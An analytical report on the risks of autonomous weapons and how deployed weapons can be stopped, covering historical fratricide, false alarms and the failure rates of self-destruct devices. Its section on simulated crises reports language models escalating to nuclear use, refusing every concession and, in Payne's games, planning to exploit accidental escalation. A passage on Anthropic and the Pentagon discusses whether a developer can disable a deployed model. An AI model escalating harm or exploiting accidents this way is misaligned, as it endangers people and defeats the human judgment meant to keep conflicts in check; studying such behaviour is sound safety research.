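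A faulty weapon's range and ammunition also limit the damage it can do. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) judges such a weapon by how much harm it can do before a person corrects it. If a gun attacks a target every two seconds and its operator needs 30 seconds to understand the fault and stop it, the gun makes 15 wrong attacks. If it needs approval for each attack, it makes at most one before the operator can step in. Scharre writes that, at the extreme, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

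A drone with one warhead can therefore make only one mistaken attack. This limits the harm from a fault in a single drone, but a software fault would affect every drone with the same software. Scharre warns that many weapons of the same type could fail at once. Even then, the two swarms in the example can destroy only what is within their range. Their battle could become a war only if it set off other automated forces nearby or if people decided to continue the fighting.

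### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Altmann and Sauer's main evidence that programs can get out of control this way comes from the American stock market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses a stock market crash of this kind to explain how AI weapons might interact in combat.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. American regulators later found that the company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000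 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones average of leading shares was down by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. It lost about 600 of those points in five minutes. The market regained most of that five-minute loss in the next 20 minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds to stop a cascade of automatic orders. Buyers came back and the price began to rise, but many shares kept falling for several more minutes, a few of them to one cent. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because it required a 10 per cent fall. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced five-minute pauses for single shares that move too far too fast. Altmann and Sauer add that small crashes and interventions still occurred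 daily when they wrote.

A trading halt works on a stock exchange because it stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by waiting. The exchange can also see every order, distinguish a cascade of automated trades from an ordinary fall in prices, and cancel trades. No equivalent authority can halt two opposing armies. Each army knows its own orders but has to guess at the enemy's, and neither can undo the deaths its weapons cause. A military could program its drones to hold fire for five seconds after every burst, but only its side would pause unless its rival had agreed to do the same.

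In other ways, war is less prone to such crashes than a market. Trading programs normally trade with each other all day, thousands of times a second, whereas weapons in a crisis mostly do nothing, and a drone takes time to reach its target. The crash is good evidence that programs can follow their owners' instructions and still produce a result that none of the owners wanted, but we can infer little from it about how often weapons would do this.

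### People who trusted the machine

The flash-war argument depends on the assumption that a person with enough time would prevent the disaster. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, members of American air-defence crews were in a position to stop mistaken attacks, but the attacks went ahead.

The Patriot is a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and the system can either fire by itself or recommend that the crew fire. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen in the jet.

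A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft had not identified itself electronically as friendly, probably because of a fault. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

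The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, hitting the radar but killing nobody. On 2 April another Patriot mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

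The board also pointed out that there had been many chances for error. The coalition had up to 60 Patriot units and flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly aircraft could have appeared on Patriot radars millions of times. If they appeared three million times, a system that made a fatal mistake once in a million would still make about three. The swarms of two nervous rivals would also encounter each other very many times if they watched each other for months.

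These incidents are stronger evidence about misidentification than about escalation, because all the aircraft and batteries belonged to allies, who had strong reasons to stop shooting. The F-16 incident most closely resembles a flash war, since an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery because of its mistaken action, but the exchange ended after one shot.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

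Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

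Altmann and Sauer list several false warnings that the two superpowers received, including one caused by sunlight on clouds. In another case, someone fed a training tape into an early-warning computer by mistake. Each time, people checked again and found the error. They had time to do so because even a missile took minutes to arrive.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have dismissed the alarm, so he can't be given sole credit for preventing a nuclear war. A program could also have concluded that the alarm was false if its designers had specified that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles and that radar had to confirm it. People have the advantage in situations the designers did not foresee. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle because they follow their instructions even when the instructions no longer fit the situation.

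The record of false alarms is also incomplete in a way that makes people look reliable, because if one had led to a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to record it.

Petrov and the Patriot crew both received a false warning from a machine, but Petrov was better placed to doubt his. He had minutes to think, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense. The Patriot crew had one minute, a single missile was plausible, and they expected to die if they waited. Operators watching two swarms would be in a situation much more like the Patriot crew's.

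### Whether leaders would stop after an accident

After a battle between machines, governments still decide what to do next, and they have often chosen to do little. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. It flew more than 100 kilometres over Pakistani territory and crashed without killing anyone. India admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. Governments have also shown restraint after losing drones.

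The missile carried no live warhead, and India and Pakistan were not in the middle of a crisis. In the example of the two swarms, by contrast, a crew is dead and each government has sensor records that seem to show the other attacking first. The southern government's records are correct, but the northern government believes its own and would need time and unusual candour to recognise that they show a flash of sunlight rather than an attack. Meanwhile, both may have other swarms waiting. An accident is easiest to forgive when it is small, isolated and quickly admitted, and a fast exchange between two automated forces might not meet those conditions.

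RAND explored how people and machines might handle such a confrontation in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. People played the governments, and signalled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

Altmann and Sauer's argument leaves out the problem of how the players used the settings. Handing control to machines may look like a good threat because it signals to a rival that any provocation will meet an immediate response. But it also removes human checks when a false alarm is most dangerous. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

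RAND calls the report exploratory. One game can show that experienced planners might overlook a danger, but it cannot show how likely they are to do so or whether a game with slower weapons would have ended better.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments replace the human players with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination 10 times, for 150 runs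 in total.

All five models escalated, often suddenly, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent. These models date from 2023 and their makers have since replaced them, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

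*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included accidental escalation in a game between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led the two sides in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from 30 options ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only that side knew the change was an accident.

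Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. In several, the models' written reasoning treated an accident as something to exploit. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, planned to take advantage of having seemed more reckless than it was. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

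Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that the models avoided them to protect their reputation. The game's scoring offers a simpler explanation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made a concession while its rival escalated would lose territory. Real leaders who back down after an accident may also lose something, but they avoid a war, and the scoring gave little value to avoiding one.

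The accident rule also makes the results look more extreme than the models' choices. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the rule turned into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals count these two cases as GPT-5.2's actions. Payne explains both cases in the text, but the objection to the totals is fair. The two cases are still informative as a test of accidents, because they show that when a player stops just short of all-out war, a single accident can start one.

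King's College London's public account of the findings, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, is less exact than the paper. It reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, whereas the paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use when they asked models for one decision at a time. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the country involved and adding sentences about the threat produced 9,514 questions, and eight models answered each one five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats of nuclear use were more common, at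 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

Even a small chance of nuclear use per decision adds up over a game's many turns, but not by enough to explain the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, someone would use them in about 48 per cent of games, but the actual figure was 95 per cent. The rest of the difference must come from other features, such as the choice of models, an opponent who keeps escalating, or the scoring. GPT-5.2 also escalated further in Payne's games when a scenario had a time limit. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000.

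Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Officers who consulted such a model once, in a hurry, would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so their results do not show whether human experts would have been more consistent.

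*When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) objects more broadly that wargames exist to study how people think under pressure, so a game between language models shows how those models behave but little about a nuclear crisis under human control.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about drones and air defences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Rivera and colleagues' results in its discussion of autonomous weapons, but the software in these weapons does a different job from a model playing a president. It can fail by mistaking a Tornado jet for a missile, but it doesn't decide whether to make a concession. None of the language-model experiments included radar, jammed signals or decisions that had to be made within a second, and each turn in Rivera and colleagues' simulation represented a day.

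Language models could still affect what happens after the first shots if a headquarters uses one to summarise the fighting and suggest responses during those ten minutes. To study the first ten seconds, researchers would have to connect two sides' weapon-control programs in a simulator and feed them false signals. Each military can use its own program in such a test, but it has to guess how its rival's works.

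## How a deployed weapon can be recalled or disabled

An operator who sees an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong targets may be able to call it back, cancel its next attack or switch it off. All of these need a working link to the weapon. Without one, the weapon stops only when it reaches a built-in limit or runs out of targets, ammunition or power.

### Recall, abort and shutdown

Most of the methods in the table are older than today's drones, so some of the examples are torpedoes and mines.

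| Method | What happens | Example | Needs a link? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The weapon breaks off its mission and returns or stands down | Spike Firefly, a small Israeli attack drone that can fly back to its operator | Yes | A usable weapon |
| Abort | The weapon drops one attack but can make another | Harop, an Israeli attack drone | Yes | An armed weapon, still in the air |
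| Remote deactivation | A command shuts the weapon down or destroys it | A wire-guided torpedo, which its submarine can shut down | Yes | An inactive torpedo or wreckage |
| Self-destruction | A timer sets off the explosive | Gator, an American air-dropped mine | No | Fragments |
| Self-neutralisation | A mechanism disables the weapon without blowing it up | Quickstrike, an American sea mine with a shutdown timer | No | A disabled mine, with its explosive inside |
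| Expiry | Fuel or battery power runs out | Harpy, when its fuel is gone | No | A crashed drone, possibly with a live warhead |

Engineers can also make a weapon expire by fitting a battery that runs out permanently after a known time. Arms-control texts call this self-deactivation. The Gator mine has such a battery in case its self-destruct timer fails.

The Harop and the Harpy come from the same manufacturer and look much alike, but only the Harop has an abort command. Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* explains that an operator watches the Harop's progress and can call off the attack. Calling it off is enough if a civilian car has just stopped beside the target, but helps less if the software keeps mistaking buses for missile launchers, because the operator then has to catch every mistake for the rest of the flight.

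Recall removes a weapon from the area with little loss, so an operator can order it even when they only suspect a fault. Many weapons cannot be recalled. The Delilah, an Israeli missile that can circle before attacking, cannot land and destroys itself if its crew aborts the mission.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 types of loitering munition, which are circling attack drones such as the Harop and Harpy. Manufacturers advertise most existing types as having a two-way data link and an abort or "wave-off" command. Bode and Watts caution that public information is too limited to establish how much control operators have in practice.

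### Five steps between a fault and a safe weapon

A stop command works only if five things happen:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop the weapon.
3. The message reaches the weapon.
4. The weapon carries out the command.
5. The weapon ends in a safe state.

The first step can fail because a faulty weapon may appear to work normally. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a failing system may keep functioning, but in a very altered way. It also cites aerospace research in which operators of more automated machines struggled to understand what the machines were doing and to intervene in time. An operator who receives no video may learn of a mistaken attack only when somebody on the ground reports it.

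Deciding to disable a weapon can take longer than diagnosing the fault. A junior operator may need a commander's permission to destroy an expensive drone in the middle of a battle, and the commander will want to know whether the fault is real. The command then has to reach the drone despite hills, distance and jamming. Radio barely works underwater, so a torpedo crew depends on a wire that can snap.

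The fourth step can fail if the fault that caused the wrong attack also disabled the software that handles commands, or if a drone has begun a dive too steep to pull out of. A weapon that doesn't respond to commands is a problem even if it never fires, and Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog because friendly forces have to keep away from it. The last step fails if the weapon shuts down over a village and falls on a house, or lands intact with a live warhead.

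If each of the five steps works 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the whole chain works 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A perfect radio link would raise this only to 66 per cent, because the other four steps could still fail. For the whole chain to work 90 per cent of the time, each step has to work about 98 per cent of the time.

The steps are unlikely to be independent. For example, jamming that blocks the stop command may also block the video that would have revealed the fault. If each step still works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of overall success can lie anywhere between 50 per cent, if no two steps fail on the same mission, and 90 per cent, if all the steps fail together. Even at 90 per cent, the stop command could work every time in training but fail whenever an enemy is jamming, if jamming occurs on one mission in ten and accounts for all the failures.

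### The damage before the weapon stops

Even a successful command takes time to arrive, and the weapon may keep attacking until then. Scharre calls the harm it could do in that time its damage potential. This depends on the length of the delay, the weapon's rate of attack, ammunition, range and warhead, and the kind of target.

A faulty weapon that attacks once every 10 seconds can make 30 wrong attacks in the five minutes its operator needs to stop it. If 100 weapons have the same software fault, they can make 3,000 in that time. Both figures assume the weapons have enough ammunition and find enough things to attack.

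| Ammunition per weapon | Delay before the stop | Wrong attacks by one weapon | Wrong attacks by 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5 minutes | 30 | 3,000 |
| Unlimited | 1 minute | 6 | 600 |
| 4 missiles | 5 minutes | 4 | 400 |
| 4 missiles | 1 minute | 4 | 400 |
| 4 missiles | 20 seconds | 2 | 200 |

A weapon with four missiles uses them up in 40 seconds. Cutting the delay before a stop command takes effect from five minutes to one therefore prevents none of its wrong attacks, although it would prevent four-fifths of them if the weapon never ran out of missiles. For small, fast-firing weapons, a smaller magazine may do more good than a faster stop command.

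Multiplying by 100 would not be reasonable for people because, as Scharre argues, thousands of soldiers would hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way.

Stopping 100 weapons is also a different problem from stopping one. The order to stop may depend on one person noticing the fault and one commander deciding to act. If each of these steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, there is a 19 per cent chance that nobody orders any of the weapons to stop. If the order goes out, each weapon still has to receive it and carry it out. At 90 per cent for each of those steps too, an average of 81 weapons would stop, about 8 of those in an unsafe state, and the other 19 would carry on attacking.

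Scharre's comparison of two anti-radar weapons shows how time and distance affect the risk from a fault. The HARM, an American missile, homes in on a radar chosen by the crew that launches it and flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, at least 33 times as long. If the same fault made both weapons mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one, the HARM would hit it only if the radar were in the missile's narrow field of view during that short flight, while the Harpy would have hours to come across it.

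Each Harpy can make only one mistaken attack, and a crew that learns of the fault can stop launching more. But Scharre notes that the crew may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. He also describes a hypothetical drone with the same sensor and several missiles. It could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles.

### When the link is lost

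Engineers have to decide before launch what a weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. The four usual choices are to return, land, wait or continue.

| Lost-link behaviour | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The weapon can still navigate and its base is still in friendly hands | It can still attack and mistakes its own side for the enemy, or an enemy follows it to the launch site |
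| Land at once | The ground below is empty and friendly | People are underneath, or a child or enemy soldier finds the live warhead first |
| Circle and wait | The interruption is short | It can still attack while it waits, or its fuel runs out and nobody has specified what it should do next |
| Continue the mission | The weapon is working properly and the situation has not changed | The operator was about to stop it, civilians have arrived or a ceasefire has begun |

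Wire-guided torpedoes commonly keep running if the wire breaks. The American Mark 48, for example, can then search for its target with its own sonar. A submarine crew firing at a warship in an empty ocean would want this, but in a busy strait the torpedo could sink a ferry.

Where a weapon goes and whether it may still attack are separate settings. A drone that flies home with its weapons locked is much safer than one that flies home ready to fire at whatever resembles a target. Locking the weapons whenever the link fails removes most of the dangers in the table, but it also gives the enemy a cheap defence. Anyone with a jammer can choose when to trigger the drone's response to a lost link, whatever response the engineers have chosen. Here, jamming would disarm the drone, and would also send it home if it is set to return to base.

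How long a drone waits before treating its link as lost also matters. If the wait is too short, the drone may abandon its mission when it passes behind a hill and loses contact for a few seconds. But if the wait is five minutes, a faulty drone that attacks every 10 seconds can make 30 wrong attacks before its lost-link behaviour begins.

In a stricter design, the operator's station continuously sends a permission signal, and the weapon can attack only while it receives that signal. For example, if 5 of 100 drones are faulty and 10 per cent of the 100 are out of contact at any moment, there is a fair chance that at least one faulty drone will miss an ordinary stop command and keep attacking. A permission signal prevents this but leaves about 10 drones unable to fight. If jamming cuts off 90 per cent of the drones, four or five faulty ones will miss the stop command, while with a permission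 signal only about 10 drones will be able to fight.

### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

Designers can also build in limits that a weapon can apply without receiving a message, using a clock, an estimate of its position and a count of its attacks. The December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts lists restrictions on what types of target a weapon can attack autonomously, for how long, over what area and how many times. Bode and Watts likewise recommend controls on how long such weapons may operate and over how large an area.

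Limits on a weapon's attacks, operating time and search area work even if nobody notices a fault. If each of 100 drones can make at most two attacks, a shared fault can cause at most 200 wrong attacks, however slowly the operators react. A limit on the number of attacks is most useful for a weapon that fires quickly. A 20-minute time limit would not restrain a drone that fires all its ammunition in 40 seconds, but it would greatly reduce the danger from a Harpy that might otherwise search all afternoon. Cutting the radius of a search area from 50 kilometres to 5 reduces the area to a hundredth of its size, and the smaller area contains a hundredth as many friendly and civilian radars if they are evenly spread.

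The military drawback of a time limit is that it requires more launches. According to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*, the Harpy can now fly missions of up to nine hours. With a one-hour limit, an army would need nine Harpies to watch the same area for that long, even if none of them found a target.

American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, have had self-destruct timers for decades. *Military Operations* (2002), by GAO, an investigative office of the US Congress, reports that soldiers can usually set the timers to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. To ensure that all the mines have gone off by the deadline, they start to self-destruct at 80 per cent of the chosen time, which is 3 hours and 12 minutes for the shortest setting. A commander who needs a full minefield for four hours therefore has to choose the 48-hour setting and keep friendly troops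 out for two days.

A weapon confined to a set area cannot attack a target that leaves it. A mobile radar can escape by driving a few kilometres, and an enemy that works out where the boundary runs can park its radars just beyond it. The weapon also needs an accurate position to stay inside the boundary. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. If the estimate might be two kilometres off, the designers have to program a boundary two kilometres inside the real one. For a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, this removes 36 per cent of the area.

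A limit on the number of attacks leaves ammunition unused. If each drone carries four missiles but may fire only two, the commander has to send twice as many drones to make the same number of attacks. The drones in a swarm could share one limit, but they would need a communications link to share their attack counts. Without a link, each drone has its own limit, and those that find no targets leave theirs unused.

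These limits apply equally to right and wrong attacks, so a faulty weapon can still make any attack they allow. They also help only if they keep working when the rest of the weapon fails. If the targeting program and the boundary check run on the same computer, one crash may disable both. A separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon's fuse is safer, although it can also fail.

### How often self-destruct devices fail

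Nobody has published failure rates for the shutdown devices in autonomous drones. The best available record comes from mines and submunitions, the bomblets that a shell or larger bomb scatters. They failed far more often in war than their makers and owners had predicted.

GAO examined American mines from the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 per cent of its self-destructing mines work on time, and that the batteries of practically all the rest run down within 120 days. At that rate, about 12 of the 116,770 Gator mines dropped by American aircraft should have failed to self-destruct, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,046.

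The Department of Defense (2002) replied that GAO's report rested on assertion and speculation. The department had some reason to doubt the contractor's count, which included 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces had recorded firing only 432. Either the contractor misidentified some mines or the military's records were incomplete. But incomplete records cannot explain the count of 1,046 unexploded Gator mines. At the claimed failure rate, aircraft would have had to drop more than 10 million Gators to leave that many, and the United States took only about 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the war. The Pentagon's own mine programme manager had also visited the contractor and judged its records thorough and accurate.

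Researchers have measured failure rates more carefully for bomblets. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines an Israeli bomblet that many governments considered the most reliable of its kind. It is designed to explode on impact, and has a self-destruct device to set it off if it does not. Manufacturers and some governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent failed. King and colleagues surveyed places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006 and found failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three sites with enough data. They excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open correctly, so the true rates may have been higher. One of the three researchers worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that opposes cluster munitions, but another was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

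| Weapon | Setting | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator mine | Kuwait, after the 1991 war | At least 0.9%, if the contractor's count is right | GAO |
| RAAM anti-tank mine | US Army study, 2000 | Over 7% with a short timer, over 10% with a long one | GAO |
| Volcano mine | US tests after 1991 | 66 of 564 (12%), including one dud that could explode | GAO |
| M85 bomblet | Lebanon, 2006 | About 10% | King and colleagues |

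Human Rights Watch cites a much higher figure for MOPMS, an American mine system whose mines soldiers could also destroy by radio. According to court documents, 40 per cent of its anti-personnel mines were dangerous duds. The documents came from a dispute over a troubled programme that ended production in 1993, so the figure is a poor guide to mines in general.

The 10 per cent failure rate for the M85 understates how often its self-destruct device failed, because the device is needed only when the bomblet has not exploded on impact. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates that at least 20 per cent of the older American M42 and M46 bomblets fail. If the M85's impact fuse also failed 20 per cent of the time, its self-destruct device failed in half the cases where it was needed. A lower fuse failure rate would mean that the device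 failed in more than half of those cases.

The self-destruct device seems to have helped so little because a single fault could disable both it and the impact fuse. Some of the unexploded bomblets examined had collided in the air or been hit by fragments before they armed, which disabled both mechanisms. In others, which had armed normally, King and colleagues suspected a faulty explosive part that both mechanisms needed. Two independent devices that each fail 10 per cent of the time would both fail only 1 per cent of the time, but devices that share a part can both fail whenever that part does.

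Tests hid the problem because testers usually fired the bomblets on to hard ground, where the impact fuse nearly always worked and the self-destruct device was rarely needed. In war, ageing, soft ground and human error cause additional failures that such tests miss. Similarly, GAO reports that no live mines remained after almost 67,000 American mines were tested at a proving ground, while a 1998 army field manual warned that 2 to 5 per cent fail to self-destruct as intended. Part of this gap may come from what the testers counted, since an unexploded mine with a dead battery may not count as live.

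A mine with a dead battery can still be dangerous, and so can a bomblet that failed to arm. The contractor's staff in Kuwait thought they had seen Gator mines explode with no apparent cause more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*, researchers put unarmed bomblets from Norwegian test firings into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and 24 per cent of them exploded (19.4 per cent of the M85s).

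Even a low failure rate leaves many dangerous weapons behind when large numbers are used. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that the roughly 100,000 M85s that British forces fired around Basra in 2003 would have left 1,000 duds at a 1 per cent failure rate. At the rate in Lebanon, they would have left about 10,000. The United States now plans to buy attack drones in similar or larger numbers.

The M85's failure rate can't be used to predict how often those drones will fail, because a gun fires the bomblet at high speed and spins it violently, and the bomblet's parts have to be tiny and cheap. A drone has a gentler launch and room for better components, and it can check its own circuits in flight. But its shutdown device may share a battery, a computer or a navigation receiver with everything else on board. Testers can find out whether this matters by cutting the link, jamming the navigation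 signal or crashing the main computer, and then checking whether the drone still shuts down.

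## Who can stop a deployed weapon in practice

Five parties might want to stop an autonomous weapon after launch: its operator, the operator's commander, the company or country that supplied it, the enemy, and an international body. Normally only the operator can send it a command. The commander has to act through the operator, and most suppliers can influence a weapon only before they deliver it. The enemy has to interfere with its signals, capture it or destroy it. An international body can act only through governments.

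### Operators

The operator of an attack drone usually relies on two radio links, one for video and one for commands. A jammer beside the target disrupts the commands more than the video, because the drone receives the commands close to the jammer, while the operator's station receives the video perhaps 10 kilometres away. The operator may then see the drone diving towards the wrong vehicle but be unable to call it off.

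Drone makers adopted onboard targeting for the final approach because of jamming, but it can leave the operator a few seconds to abort. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module called TFL-1 that steers a drone through roughly the last 500 metres after the pilot locks it on to a target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. If a jammer blocks commands within 300 metres of the target, the pilot can abort only during the first 7 seconds. Even without jamming, hills or buildings may cut the link as the drone descends.

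Pilots of the fibre-optic drones that Russia and Ukraine both used widely in 2025 keep video and control until impact unless the cable breaks.

Some drones can continue without their operators for much longer. Ukraine's security service said that in its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile networks, and drones that lost the signal used onboard software to follow planned routes. That month Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but if it is accurate, a V2U that loses its link could make a mistake that its operator can neither see nor correct.

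Militaries also cut links deliberately, because a transmitter reveals its position. A drone can still receive a stop command with its own transmitter off, but its operator would get no video, so somebody else would have to notice a mistake. Sending the command could also expose the operator's position.

Armies do not publish how often abort commands get through under jamming. The commands probably fail most often near a defended target, where the operator also has the clearest view of what the drone is about to hit.

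### Commanders

Commanders rarely have a separate link to the weapon, so an order to stop it has to go through the operator. They have more control over later attacks, because they can halt further launches, shrink a search area or change a weapon's mode without contacting a weapon already in the air.

These precautions can fail too. After a Patriot battery killed two British airmen in March 2003, American crews kept launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Ten days later, a Patriot killed an American Navy pilot. According to Scharre, a commander had ordered the launchers to be ready in case the crew needed them, but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

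### Suppliers of exported weapons

In March 2025 the United States paused weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing to Ukraine, and some Europeans began to ask whether it could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no "kill switch". No public evidence contradicts this, although most buyers cannot inspect all the software.

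The United States could eventually ground foreign-owned F-35s without a kill switch, because their owners depend on it for spare parts, software updates and data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Withholding these would degrade a fleet over weeks or months, but it could not stop an attack in progress.

A supplier can also restrict a weapon before delivery. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Such a restriction cannot be jammed because it needs no communications link, but the supplier has to decide in advance what to prevent.

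Suppliers keep more control when a weapon depends on a service they run. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine to registered terminals. This cut off Russian troops, who had been using smuggled terminals for communication and on some attack drones. But the restriction cut only the link, so a drone programmed to continue without one could still have attacked.

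### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, American courts considered whether an AI developer could interfere with its software during a military operation. Anthropic, an American company, supplies the Pentagon with versions of its language model Claude. Anthropic has publicly listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. None of these involves steering a weapon in flight.

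Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, excluding it from military contracts.

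Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a memorandum supporting the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

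In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) replied that under existing arrangements it had "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence" Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified systems. It could influence the model only before deployment.

A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, accepted this account on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why Anthropic had no switch:

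- Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards.
- A deployed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that model before they install it.
- Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot affect the model's behaviour.

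Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a contract term. If the Pentagon had broken it on a classified network, Anthropic could not have seen the breach directly or prevented it.

Much of the technical evidence came from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public-sector business, but the Pentagon, which controls the systems and had a strong motive to contradict him, did not do so. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. The Pentagon's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

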